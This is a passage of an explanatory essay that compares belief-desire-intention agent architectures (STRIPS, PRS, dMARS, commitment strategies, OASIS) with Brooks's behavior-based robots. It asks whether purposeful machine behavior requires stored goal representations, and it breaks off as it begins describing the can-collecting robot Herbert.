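# Belief-desire-intention architectures and behavior-based robotics: does purposeful behavior need represented goals?

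## The question and the machines that raised it

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures and behavior-based robotics are two ways of building machines that pursue goals in a changing environment. Both date from the mid-1980s. A BDI system stores its goals and adopted plans as data in memory, and a program called the interpreter uses that data to choose the next action. A behavior-based robot runs several circuits in parallel, each connecting sensors to motors for one activity, such as avoiding obstacles or following a wall, and it stores no goal that determines what it does. Both designs have produced behavior that looks purposeful, so comparing them is a useful way to test the old philosophical question of whether something must represent a goal in order to act for it.

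A robot that wanders through offices, picks up empty soda cans and brings them home seems to act with a purpose. Jonathan Connell built roughly this robot, Herbert, at MIT in the late 1980s. Must anything inside it represent the goal of collecting cans? The answer depends on which of several meanings of "purpose" one has in mind. One reason to say yes is that the steady arrival of cans would otherwise look like luck.

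### Whose purpose?

The robot could have the goal of collecting cans in three senses. Connell wanted the cans collected, and that would be true even if the robot never collected one. An observer, even one who knows nothing about the wiring, would also say that the robot is after the cans. Finally, part of the robot's own memory might hold the goal, and the rest of the robot might use it. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) separates the first two senses. Two of the open problems he lists for his field do not require a goal in the robot's memory. One is to make the robot meet its designer's long-term goals, such as cleaning a floor, and the other is to make it appear to an observer to have coherent goals.

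Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional system", which covers anything whose behavior people can predict by crediting it with beliefs, desires and good sense. They concede that almost anything qualifies. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who points out that one can consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want current. Shoham objects that this description "does not buy us anything", since we already understand the switch. For a complicated machine, a description in terms of beliefs and desires can be the shortest good one available, and Wooldridge and Jennings recommend it on those grounds, though it doesn't establish what is in the machine's memory.

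*Purposive competence* is the ability to reach an end reliably from varied starting points and despite disturbances, whatever the mechanism. A wind-up toy that rolls into a bin only when it starts from one chalk mark on the floor does not have it. An *explicit goal representation* is a separate internal state that stands for an end and that other parts of the system read when choosing what to do. The comment "collects cans" in the source code of Connell's robot would stand for an end, but it would not qualify because no part of the robot would read it.

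An *implicit goal* is an end that a system reliably reaches although no separate state in it represents that end. To establish that a robot has one, an observer has to do more than watch. The observer has to move the cans, shut a door, switch the robot on in a different room, and see whether it still brings the cans home. Finally, a *design-time goal* is an end that the designer or a compiler wrote down but that the running machine does not store as data. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the research institute SRI, used goals of this kind. *New Approaches to Robotics*, by Brooks (also 1991), reports that the programmer specified goals the robot should try to satisfy, and that software then turned the whole specification into logic gates and delay elements.

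### Sense, model, plan, act

Both schools reacted against an earlier approach, which Brooks calls the sense-model-plan-act framework. The robot senses its surroundings, builds a model of them, uses the model to plan, and then moves. The best-known example is Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera. SRI (then the Stanford Research Institute) developed it between 1966 and 1972.

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, describes five levels in the robot's design. The lowest was the vehicle, linked by radio to a computer elsewhere in the building. The second consisted of elementary commands such as ROLL and TILT, and the third of packaged skills such as PUSH, each with some error correction of its own. The fourth was a planner, STRIPS, which arranged skills into sequences, and the fifth was a program that carried out and monitored the resulting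 plan. The software centered on a single model of the world, a global data structure that the other routines could read and change.

STRIPS is worth seeing in a little detail, because it is about as plain a case of a represented goal as one could ask for. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, wrote the state of the world as a set of logical formulas and the goal as one more formula. A small problem in their notation looks like this:

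```
World now:  ATR(a), AT(B, b), AT(C, c)
Goal:       AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a)
Action:     push(k, m, n)
```

The robot is at location a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have both boxes at a. The action moves an object k from place m to place n. Its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. Its effects are a list of facts to delete from the model (robot at m, object at m) and a list of facts to add (robot at n, object at n).

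STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the current model. Here the proof fails, and the program treats the unfinished proof as the "difference" between the world and the goal. It looks for an action whose added facts would let the proof continue. Pushing B from b to a would work, but the robot has to be at b first, so being at b becomes a subgoal, which a second action, goto, achieves. STRIPS updates the model as if the robot had taken both actions, then returns to the original goal. The finished plan is goto(a, b), push(B, b, a), goto(a, c), push(C, c, a). STRIPS completes this plan before the robot moves.

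Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, the technical note that preceded the published paper, write the task "push a box to place b" as (∃u)(BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some u is a box and is at b. Replacing BOX with CAN and b with "home" gives the can robot's task, "bring a can home". The planner uses this formula whenever it checks whether it has finished. For a robot built like Shakey, then, the answer to the question about the cans is yes, and the formula is the represented goal.

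### Why it was too slow, and what exactly was slow

STRIPS took 113, 66 and 123 seconds of computer time to find plans for three test problems. Fikes and Nilsson attach little importance to these times because most of the program ran as slow interpreted code, and a modern machine would make them trivial. Brooks reports that robots of this type could often take one to five minutes or more to complete one full cycle. He says most of the processing time went into perception and building the world model, and relatively little into planning and acting.

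A long cycle is more than a nuisance because the world can change before it ends. If somebody moves box C while the program is still working, the plan contains a push whose precondition is now false. Kaelbling (1987) wrote in *An architecture for intelligent reactive systems* that a robot is not reactive if it follows its plan without checking that its operations are having their intended effects, and that this is acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings.

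Shakey's setting was engineered. The walls were plain and evenly lit, with dark baseboards to mark where they met the floor, and the only furniture was large painted blocks and wedges. Brooks mentions that the experimenters had a "gremlin" who secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and that the robot never perceived the move, only sometimes the changed scene afterwards. The sun was the only moving thing that the Stanford Cart, a contemporary of Shakey's, had to deal with, but the shifting shadows confused the Cart's estimate of its own position, and it failed.

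Shakey's designers had thought about how it could recover when something interfered with a plan. Nilsson reprints the outline of an experiment, with expected rather than recorded results, in which an operator types an English command to block a certain door with box 2. A language program converts the command into the stored goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2). While the robot is on its way, the experimenters put an unknown box in front of a door it needs. A vision routine finds the box, names it and enters it in the model, and the monitoring program finds another route, through a different room, that fits the same general plan. The stored goal is part of what makes this work, because it specifies what the new route has to help achieve. But the box stays where the experimenters put it, whereas people in an office move around, and according to Brooks nobody ever extended these early systems to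 a world that kept moving.

### Two responses

Brooks dates the rethinking to around 1984, when several groups began, somewhat independently, to call for robots that acted on the time scales of animals and people and coped with bad sensors and surprises. His own group started building mobile robots late that year. In 1986 he published a design he called the subsumption architecture, in which new layers of circuitry override or block signals in existing layers through fixed wires. The first robot to use it, Allen, used sonar to keep away from people and furniture. Brooks had finished his essay "Intelligence without Representation" by 1987, though it wasn't published until 1991, so the strong version of the position dates from the early years of this work.

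The other response developed over the same months. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that because people have limited time to think, they settle on plans and then mostly stick to them, and that an intention is therefore different from a strong desire. The BDI vocabulary follows that distinction. A *desire* is an objective the agent could pursue, and desires may conflict. An *intention* is a course of action the agent has adopted and will keep to until a stated condition is met.

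At SRI, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky were building software along these lines, the Procedural Reasoning System. Their paper *Procedural Knowledge* (1986) set out a formal way to write down procedures for achieving particular goals. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987) described a mobile robot "endowed with the psychological attitudes of belief, desire, and intention".

Georgeff and Lansky's system came out of the same institute as Shakey, but it was not the kind of planner that Brooks attacked. They criticize earlier planners much as Brooks did, for overly strong expectations about the environment, overly constrained plans, and too much commitment. Their robot needs only a partly worked-out plan before it starts to act, and it can change its goals and intentions as the situation changes. They tested the system on Flakey, a later SRI robot, in a space-station scenario that combined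 navigation with an emergency task. One staged scenario is modest evidence, but it does show that a machine can store its goals and still respond to events.

Flakey was also the robot on which Rosenschein and Kaelbling ran their compiled circuits. Within a few years, the same robot had run both with goals stored as data and with circuits compiled from goals that were no longer represented at run time.

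Both sides wanted timely action but disagreed about what a machine has to store to achieve it. Georgeff and Lansky thought a system's beliefs, desires and intentions had to be explicit so that the system could manipulate and reason about them. Brooks thought his robots could do without these explicit representations, and eventually that robots in general could.

### Three denials that tend to arrive together

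Brooks is hard to interpret partly because he denies several things at once. People often quote these denials as one doctrine, but none of them entails the others. His robots keep no central model of the world. They also have no central controller. Their layers run in parallel, and when two layers send conflicting commands to a motor, a conflict-resolution scheme, such as a fixed order of priority, settles the conflict. In a separate passage, Brooks says that he rejects explicit representations of goals within the machine but allows representations that are partial models of the world.

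It is easy to imagine machines that combine represented goals, world models and central control in different ways. A can-collecting robot with no map could have one memory cell, set to either "find can" or "go home", that every circuit consults, giving it a represented goal but no world model. A single table that lists a motor command for every sensor reading is clearly a central controller, yet none of its entries represents a goal. Several layers could also each store a target, which would give a robot represented goals without a central controller.

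The evidence from slow robots is more relevant to some of these claims than to others. Brooks describes the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a US military project of the early 1980s to drive a vehicle along a paved road. The first attempts built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path through it, and they failed because the cameras could not provide an accurate model. Two teams, at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon, then succeeded with programs that found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it. I think this is a good argument against complete world models.

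This is a good argument against complete world models, but not against storing a destination. The minutes Shakey-style robots spent on each cycle don't count against stored goals either, because the model took up most of that time and the goal was one line of logic.

In his 1991 papers, Brooks comes closest to addressing stored goals when he argues that a control system with no internal expectations about what should happen next can take advantage of lucky accidents and respond easily when circumstances change. That may be right, but it counts against rigid expectations more than against goals, and Georgeff and Lansky claimed to have loosened the expectations while keeping the goals.

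The question about purpose concerns the denial of represented goals, and it has two forms. The first is whether represented goals are necessary for purposive competence. A single robot that reliably brings cans home without storing the goal is enough to show that they are not, at least for tasks like that one. The second is what represented goals add in the machines that have them, and answering it requires comparing robots. Suppose the office switches from soda cans to paper cups. With a Shakey-style robot, somebody changes CAN to CUP in the formula, supplies a way of recognizing cups, and leaves the rest to the planner. With a robot whose goal is only implicit, somebody has to find out which circuits were specific to cans. How much work that takes depends on the circuits, and on how often people change what they want fetched.

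## Belief-desire-intention systems: purpose as stored commitment

People who build BDI systems think a machine should store its purposes because it rarely has time to work them out from scratch. They draw on the planning theory of Bratman, who describes an intention as part of a plan that is usually incomplete. In his view, much of a plan's effect is on what a person thinks about before acting on it.

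### Why a limited reasoner needs intentions

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a machine design that later writers call IRMA. They begin by observing that decision theorists took a set of options as given and asked which was best, while AI planners, including the designers of STRIPS, took a goal as given and searched for steps that would reach it. An agent has to do both before changes in the world make the answer out of date.

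A real agent has limited computing power, so it cannot work out the best action from scratch at every instant and has to leave some questions settled. A woman who plans to attend a meeting this afternoon stops weighing other uses of the afternoon and thinks about how to get there. She rules out anything that would clash with the meeting, and she can plan the rest of her day assuming she will attend. A desire to attend would not have these effects on its own, because it would have to compete with her other desires every time she thought about the afternoon.

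Plans save thought in this way only if they are stable, meaning that the agent does not reconsider them every time it learns something new. They also have to be partial, since nobody knows enough about the future to fill in every detail. A person can decide to buy a book without deciding which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. She then has to settle those details before it is too late to carry out the plan, which gives her something definite to think about. Leaving details open also avoids needless conflicts between plans. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan simply to buy it.

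The machine's *compatibility filter* throws out options that conflict with existing plans before the machine weighs them. A *filter override* lets some conflicting options through, so that the machine can abandon a plan that events have made foolish. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new picture tube to fix a dead terminal display and finds that the contrast is turned down. Turning it up conflicts with the intention to replace the tube, but the override lets Rosie consider it, which saves a tube. In another version, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie weighs repair against replacement and chooses repair, which is slightly better, but the improvement is too small to justify the time spent deciding. In a third, Rosie ignores a slightly better spare tube lying beside the terminal. This is sensible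 if comparing the tubes would have kept Rosie from more important work, but a mistake if the comparison would have been quick.

With a more sensitive override, the agent wastes more time deliberating, and with a less sensitive one it misses more improvements. Bratman and colleagues accept that no design avoids both errors, and experimenters later used simulated agents to measure how often reconsidering is worthwhile.

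In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani explains that the filter and its override must use fewer resources than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. They must also be imperfect, because an override that let through only the options the agent would go on to choose would make deliberation unnecessary. Bratman's case for intentions therefore depends mainly on deliberation being slow relative to the pace of events. A robot that could choose well from its current sensor readings in a few milliseconds would not benefit from the filter.

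Some philosophers object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent, who has reason enough to treat intentions and desires separately if they play different roles in the machine. That seems right for engineering, though it makes the claim more modest. Something in the machine must play the role of an intention, but the argument so far leaves open what form it takes.

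### What has to be stored

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, by then at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, took up the question of storage directly. They consider a system that manages aircraft arriving at an airport. At any moment, it can request that a plane change speed, lengthen or shorten its path, or hold. People ask it to land flight QF001 at 19:00, to land QF003 at 19:01 and to get as many planes as possible onto the runway, and it may be unable to do all of these. The wind changes, and the system receives wind data only from spot readings that some of the aircraft send.

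No single reading covers the whole wind field, so the system has to store beliefs and update them. Rao and Georgeff allow that a system could do without stored desires if it generated its objectives, or their priorities, on the spot.

Rao and Georgeff argue that a system needs intentions to avoid two problems. If it recalculates its best course of action whenever anything changes, more things change while it does so, and it may spend its time calculating when it should be directing planes. If it runs a chosen course to the end like an ordinary computer program, it may carry on long after the course has stopped making sense. They propose that the system keep its chosen course and reconsider it only when something potentially significant happens, which requires the system to store what it chose.

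Given the concession about desires, the argument supports storing decisions much more strongly than storing wants. A can-collecting robot could work out that a can is worth having each time one came into view. But once a filing cabinet hides the desk from its camera, it cannot so easily recompute its earlier decision to fetch the can on that desk.

It also relies on the assumption, which Rao and Georgeff state in passing, that the system can recognize a potentially significant change instantly. If recognizing a change took as long as recalculating the plan, storing the plan would save no time. This is Cariani's condition that the filter must take little computation. Programmers meet it in practice by writing simple tests for the changes that matter.

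### The interpreter loop

The program that runs a BDI agent repeats a short cycle. In plain words, Rao and Georgeff's version goes like this:

```
repeat:
    read the queue of events and list the options they raise
    choose some of those options
    add the chosen ones to the intentions
    if an intention calls for a basic action now, do it
    put new outside events on the queue
    drop desires and intentions that have succeeded
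    drop desires and intentions that have become impossible
```

An event can come from outside, such as a new sensor reading, or from inside, such as a new subgoal. The option generator proposes things the agent could do in response to events, and deliberation selects among them. The agent takes at most one basic action before it observes the world again, so it stays responsive even while following a long plan. In the last two steps, the interpreter compares stored desires and intentions with current beliefs, which requires a record of what the agent was trying to do.

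Rao and Georgeff present this loop as an idealization. If beliefs, desires and intentions were arbitrary logical formulas, working out what followed from them might never finish. Practical systems therefore use simpler representations. Beliefs are plain facts about the present, with no "or" or "if". The agent gets its courses of action from a *plan library*, a set of prewritten plans. Its intentions are stacks of partly executed plans, like the stack a program keeps when one procedure calls another.

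The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Lansky ran on Flakey, works this way, and so does its industrial successor, dMARS. Rao later designed AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language that keeps the essentials of PRS without the implementation detail. *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998) defines dMARS precisely. Each plan has a *trigger*, the event that makes it worth considering; a *precondition*, which the agent must believe before it can start the plan; and a *body*, which contains basic actions and subgoals.

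### A can-collecting library

Five plans, written below in a notation close to AgentSpeak, are enough to run a simple version of the can robot. Each plan starts with its trigger, followed by the precondition after the colon and the body after the arrow. A plus sign marks something new, an exclamation mark marks a goal to achieve, and C and L stand for any can and any location.

```
P1  +seen(C, L)     : hand_empty      <- !collected(C)
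P2  +!collected(C)  : true            <- !holding(C); !at(home); release(C)
P3  +!holding(C)    : seen(C, L)      <- !at(L); grasp(C)
P4  +!at(L)         : open(corridor)  <- drive(corridor, L)
P5  +!at(L)         : open(lobby)     <- drive(lobby, L)
```

**The robot finds a can.** The camera picks out can7 on a desk, and the belief seen(can7, desk) goes onto the event queue. It matches the trigger of P1, and the robot's hand is empty, so the interpreter starts a new stack with P1 on it. The only step in P1 is a subgoal, collected(can7). The interpreter posts this as an event, finds that P2 responds to it, and puts P2 on top of P1. P2 in turn begins with the subgoal of holding the can, which brings in P3, and P3 begins with the subgoal of being at the desk. Both P4 and P5 would do for that. If the interpreter takes the first one that fits, the stack now looks like this, with the top plan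 first:

```
P4  drive(corridor, desk)            for at(desk)
P3  next: grasp(can7)                for holding(can7)
P2  next: !at(home); release(can7)   for collected(can7)
P1  nothing further                  for the sighting of can7
```

The robot starts to drive. Each row records the purpose of the row above it, so an engineer could stop the robot in the corridor and see why it is there. When the robot reaches the desk, the interpreter removes P4 and continues with the grasp in P3. No plan specifies how the others work. For example, P2 sets the goal of the robot being at home but includes nothing about corridors.

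**The route home is blocked.** Holding the can, the robot has P4 on top of its stack again, this time to get home, and a delivery of furniture fills the corridor. The drive action fails. What happens next depends on the language. In dMARS, the event behind a subgoal carries a record of the plans that have already failed, so that the interpreter does not retry them. It finds that P5 also answers the goal of being at home and that the lobby is open:

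```
P5  drive(lobby, home)               for at(home)
P2  next: release(can7)              for collected(can7)
P1  nothing further                  for the sighting of can7
```

The robot still has its goal after the first way of achieving it has failed. In their survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan report that several languages try alternatives automatically. If every plan for a subgoal fails, the interpreter goes down the stack and tries another way of achieving the goal below. In Jason, a widely used dialect of AgentSpeak, the programmer writes a recovery plan instead. A dMARS programmer could also give P4 a maintenance condition, a fact that has to stay true while the plan runs. With "corridor open" as the condition, the robot could abandon the route when it saw the furniture, without waiting for the drive action to fail.

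This kind of intelligence is more limited than that of Shakey, whose planner could put together a sequence of steps that nobody had written out. As d'Inverno and colleagues point out, dMARS agents do no planning from first principles, because the programmer writes every plan at design time. The agent uses its stored goal to select among these plans, but relies on the programmer's knowledge that they will work. A plan can itself be a planning procedure, though. Georgeff and Lansky gave Flakey procedures that worked out a route from a rough map of rooms and corridors. Our five-plan robot has no such procedure, so its intention fails if furniture blocks both the corridor and the lobby.

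The robot is on its way to the desk when someone puts can7 in its hand. It now believes holding(can7), so it should turn round and go home.

Whether the robot does this depends on what kind of goal holding(can7) is. De Silva and colleagues distinguish *procedural* goals, which are things to do, from *declarative* goals, which are states to bring about. An agent drops a declarative goal once it believes the state already holds. In that case, the interpreter would remove P3 and P4 and go on to the next step of P2, going home. A procedural goal is generally independent of the agent's beliefs, so the robot would drive on to the desk and try to grasp a can it was already holding.

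PRS, Jason and several other well-known systems treat goals procedurally, according to de Silva and colleagues. A programmer can work around this by adding a sixth plan that does nothing when the robot already holds the can. But the interpreter checks preconditions when it picks a plan, so the extra plan helps only if the robot receives the can before starting P3. If the robot receives the can during P3, the programmer needs to have built in a test for success, which can be done in Jason using known patterns.

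The same distinction determines what happens when the grip fails. Suppose the fingers miss the can but the grasp action still reports success. In *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues describe two kinds of goal. An *achieve* goal stays on the stack until the agent believes it has come about, while a *perform* goal is removed as soon as the agent has adopted a plan for it. With a perform goal, the robot goes home with an empty hand and releases nothing. With an achieve goal, the interpreter detects that the robot still isn't holding the can and looks for another plan.

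Both kinds of goal are explicit representations by the definition given earlier, because the interpreter reads the symbol holding(can7) when it chooses P3. The interpreter does little else with a procedural goal, but it can also check a declarative goal against its beliefs to see whether the goal has been met, as STRIPS did with its goal formula. So "the goal is stored" can mean rather different things even within the BDI family, and much of the flexibility that people credit to stored goals comes from checking them against beliefs.

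Stacks also let an agent suspend a task and resume it later. In Georgeff and Lansky's space-station scenario, the robot is fetching a wrench for an astronaut when a warning light shows a fault in one of the station's jets. It deals with the fault first and then goes back for the wrench. They implemented much of this on Flakey, with a person at a keyboard simulating the fault. An interrupted BDI agent doesn't have to work out again what it was doing, because the suspended stack contains the next step. But multiple stacks can conflict. If our robot sees a second can before it has grasped the first, P1 starts a second stack, and the programmer has to decide which stack controls the hand.

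### How long to stay committed

The trace leaves open when the robot should give up. A *commitment strategy* is the rule that says when an agent drops or reconsiders an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three such rules in a logic of branching time, where each moment has one past and many possible futures. "Inevitable" means true on every future path and "optional" means true on at least one. The sign ◇ means "at some time". An agent that intends φ in the required sense intends that φ will inevitably come about, and it keeps that intention until a condition holds:

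```
Blind:          BEL(φ)
Single-minded:  BEL(φ)  or  not BEL(optional ◇φ)
Open-minded:    BEL(φ)  or  not GOAL(optional ◇φ)
```

A blindly committed agent stops trying only when it believes it has succeeded, so a robot of this kind keeps looking for can7 even if a cleaner has thrown it away. A single-minded robot also stops once it no longer believes that getting the can is possible. An open-minded robot also stops if it no longer has the goal, for instance because the people in the office have decided to leave their cans where they are.

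The open-minded robot will also give up on the missing can, even though the formula doesn't mention possibility. In the 1991 logic, an agent can have something as a goal only if it believes it could come about. Once the robot stops believing that, it drops both the goal and the intention. Agents can also mix the rules. Rao and Georgeff single out one that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It may change its goals, but while it has a goal, it doesn't keep looking for better ways to achieve it.

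These definitions support some theorems, but the theorems guarantee less than they seem to. Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually come to believe this. It actually succeeds only if its beliefs are also true, a condition that Rao and Georgeff acknowledge is hard for real agents to meet. They also note that a single-minded agent must keep believing that its end is possible, which it cannot control. The logic is better at stating exactly what a designer wants from commitment than at showing that a machine will achieve its goals.

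A belief-desire-intention system does capture one important feature of purpose, the difference between what an agent intends and the side effects it expects. A person who goes to the dentist for a filling may be certain that it will hurt without intending to be hurt. Similarly, in the 1991 logic, an agent that intends one thing and believes another will always accompany it does not have to intend the other. The can robot drains its battery on every trip, so an observer who only counted outcomes would see a drained battery as often as a delivered can. But the robot's stack contains a goal to deliver the can and no goal to drain the battery.

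### Air traffic and air combat

The best-known application of these ideas in Rao and Georgeff's work is OASIS, a prototype air-traffic system for Sydney's Kingsford Smith airport. It estimated when each arriving plane would land, looked for the landing order with the least total delay, and advised controllers how to achieve it, according to a short project description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*. Each arriving aircraft had its own software agent, and other agents modeled the wind, checked trajectories, coordinated the rest and worked out the landing order. Up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. When Rao and Georgeff wrote in 1995, the system was being tested with live radar data alongside the airport's normal operations.

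The sequencing agent was single-minded. It kept to its chosen landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. Rao and Georgeff point out that this departs from classical decision theory, under which any change in the wind should prompt the agent to recalculate the whole sequence, even if every plane could still land on time. The single-minded agent will sometimes miss a slightly better order, but it saves computation and presumably spares controllers and pilots a stream of revised instructions.

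OASIS shows that designers could run this kind of commitment on live data with many agents at once. It is weaker evidence that the commitment improved the system, because Rao and Georgeff do not compare it with a sequencer that recalculated more often.

OASIS also had a purpose that it apparently did not store. A plane can meet its landing time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but the aircraft agents' plan libraries contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. An agent choosing from such a library saves fuel without consulting a goal of saving fuel. Fuel economy was therefore a design-time goal in a system that its builders describe entirely in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Every plan library probably contains some purposes of this kind, because whoever writes the plans has already ruled out the ones they dislike.

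A second application was an air-combat simulator that had used FORTRAN rules to model how pilots reason. After its developers replaced the rules with BDI plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

Rao and Georgeff credit the saving to a high-level language that let users write down their own knowledge without low-level programming. Such a language would have helped whether or not the simulated pilots stored goals, so only part of the saving can plausibly count as evidence for stored goals. Rao and Georgeff also stress that an agent can invoke a plan by its purpose, so adding a plan doesn't require changing the existing ones. In the can library, P2 sets the goal of being at home, and the interpreter finds a plan that achieves it. If the office installs an elevator, somebody can add a P6 that uses it without changing P2. If P2 instead called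 the corridor routine by name, somebody would have to find and edit that call and any others like it.

### What the data structures are for

In the same 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff concede that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have identifiable data structures for each. They build their own systems with such structures because they are useful when the system has to communicate with people or other software, and because they expect them to make a system easier to build, maintain and verify.

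This is compatible with the argument about the air-traffic dilemma, which required the system to keep a record of its chosen course. The dilemma shows that some lasting difference in the machine has to preserve the decision, but not that this difference has to be stored in one place under a label. A circuit that stayed in one state until a can reached home could also preserve a decision. On Rao and Georgeff's account, the label mostly helps the people who work with the machine. They can find out from the stack why the robot is in the lobby, and change that reason by changing a plan.

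PRS could also store statements about its own state in its database, including statements of its current goals. Metalevel procedures, as Georgeff and Lansky call them, used this information to choose between rival plans and to decide which of two conflicting tasks, such as the wrench or the jet, came first. A designer could fix the order of two tasks in advance, but when dozens of tasks arrive in unforeseen combinations, it helps if the machine can look up its current goals.

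## Behavior-based robots: purpose without a stored goal

A BDI agent stores its decisions because remaking them would take too much time. The robots that Rodney Brooks and his students built at MIT from late 1984 onward store far less, because they remake most of their decisions many times a minute from current sensor readings. Brooks's slogan for this was "The world is its own best model." *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that the world is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know, so the trick is to "sense it appropriately and often enough".

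The same reasoning applies to intentions. If a robot has stored a decision to fetch the can on a certain desk and somebody takes the can, the decision is out of date. A robot that reacts only to cans it currently senses doesn't have this problem, but it won't respond to a can hidden behind a filing cabinet.

### Small machines joined by wires

A program in Brooks's subsumption architecture is a network of small finite state machines. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. A turnstile, for example, switches between locked and unlocked. Brooks gives each machine a few timers and a few registers, which hold small numbers. In each state, a machine does one of three things. It waits for a message to arrive or a timer to run out, it tests its registers to choose which of two other states to enter, or it calculates something from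 its registers and sends the result to a register or out along a wire.

The messages are numbers 8 or 16 bits long, or a single bit on some robots. They carry no labels, so a 7 might be a distance on one wire and a heading on another, depending on the machines at the two ends. Each new message overwrites the last, and a sender may well send ten for every one the receiver examines. No machine can read another's registers. The designer lays out all the wires beforehand, and the program cannot add any while it runs.

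A BDI interpreter would be very awkward to build from these parts, because its stacks grow and shrink while it runs and each entry refers to another. Brooks concedes that somebody could build one, since his networks can in principle compute anything a computer can, but he thinks it would hardly be in the spirit of the design. His robots therefore lacked stored goals partly because of the parts they were built from. They did have memory, in the form of states and registers, and Brooks says plainly that his architecture does not limit a robot to pure reaction.

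The designer builds the network in layers, each of which connects sensing to action for one activity. The bottom layer must work on its own before the designer wires a second layer to it, leaving the existing machines unchanged. A new layer can take control in two ways. With *suppression*, it replaces messages arriving at an existing machine's input with its own, which the machine handles as if they had come from the usual source. With *inhibition*, it blocks messages at a machine's output without replacing them.

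```
                     new layer silent      new layer sending
Suppressed input     "turn 10° left"       "turn 40° right"
Inhibited output     "go forward"          no message
```

Both effects wear off quickly. In the 1990 version, a message's effect lasts two clock ticks, each about 0.04 seconds on most of the robots. A layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the older layer regains the wire in less than a tenth of a second. In earlier versions, one message was enough, and the designer set a longer period for its effect to last. The older layer keeps running throughout, as Brooks had already noted in the first journal paper on the design, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986).

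So these networks have no general commitment strategy of the kind Rao and Georgeff defined. A layer normally controls the motors for as long as its sensors and timers keep it sending commands.

### Allen: avoid, wander, explore

Allen had sonar sensors and a way of measuring how far its wheels had carried it. Its network ran as a simulation on a separate computer. The lowest of its three layers kept it away from things. Each sonar echo counted as a force pushing the robot away, and the force fell with the square of the distance:

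```
push = − Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²
```

Here dᵢ is the distance to the object that produced echo i, and uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing toward that object. If the total push was above a threshold, Allen moved in the direction of the push. A separate reflex stopped Allen if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it.

Suppose a person stands one meter east of Allen, a wall is two meters to the west, and there are no other echoes. The person repels Allen westward with a force of 1, and the wall repels it eastward with a force of ¼. The net force is ¾ to the west, so with a threshold of, say, ½, Allen starts moving. As it moves, the two forces become more equal, and after about 13 centimeters the net force drops to the threshold and Allen stops. If the person steps closer, it moves again. Brooks is willing to call these forces an internal representation, but they represent obstacles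 rather than a goal. The goal of keeping clear of people is implicit because no register stores it.

The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it generated a random heading and added it as a vector to the push from the obstacles. The resulting command suppressed the simpler one from the layer below. Allen now moved around the room while still avoiding people, and the halt reflex worked as before.

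Allen's third layer made it explore. This layer used the sonar to look for distant places and chose a heading, which suppressed the random heading from the wander layer. The push from obstacles was still added to this heading, so the robot did not go exactly where the explore layer sent it. The explore layer used wheel measurements to track how far and in which direction Allen had actually gone, and sent corrections. Allen could therefore get round a chair while crossing a room, even though the explore layer had no information about chairs.

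Allen is an awkward example for the claim that a robot can do without represented goals. Brooks describes its top layer as one that would "select a goal to head towards". The chosen heading lasts for the trip, and other machines use it to control the robot's movement, so it comes close to an explicit goal representation. Brooks's point about Allen is that the explore layer, built from the same sort of small machines as the avoid layer, usefully influences the robot without a central controller or a central model.

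Some of the smaller robots from Brooks's laboratory are better examples. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars whose three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates and single-bit wires. One layer made each car approach moving objects, and another stopped it from hitting anything. Together, the two layers made the car follow people at a short distance, which neither layer did alone.

Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams, hid in dark places near people. Its lower layer drove it in a spiral until its light sensor registered darkness. Its upper layer found the direction of a sound by comparing when it reached two microphones. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, this layer sent Squirt in a straight line toward where the noise had been. When that run timed out, the lower layer took over again and found the nearest dark spot. The program took up 1,300 bytes. Squirt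 had to retain the direction of a noise for some minutes, but no register represented being near people.

### How Herbert fetched a can

Herbert had a much harder job than these, since it had to bring soda cans back to where it had started. Jonathan Connell described the robot in his 1989 report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*. More than 40 processes ran on 24 small onboard processors. Thirty infrared sensors detected nearby obstacles, a compass gave the heading, and a laser scanner produced one coarse depth image per second of the area up to about twelve feet ahead. Fifteen of the behaviors controlled only the arm.

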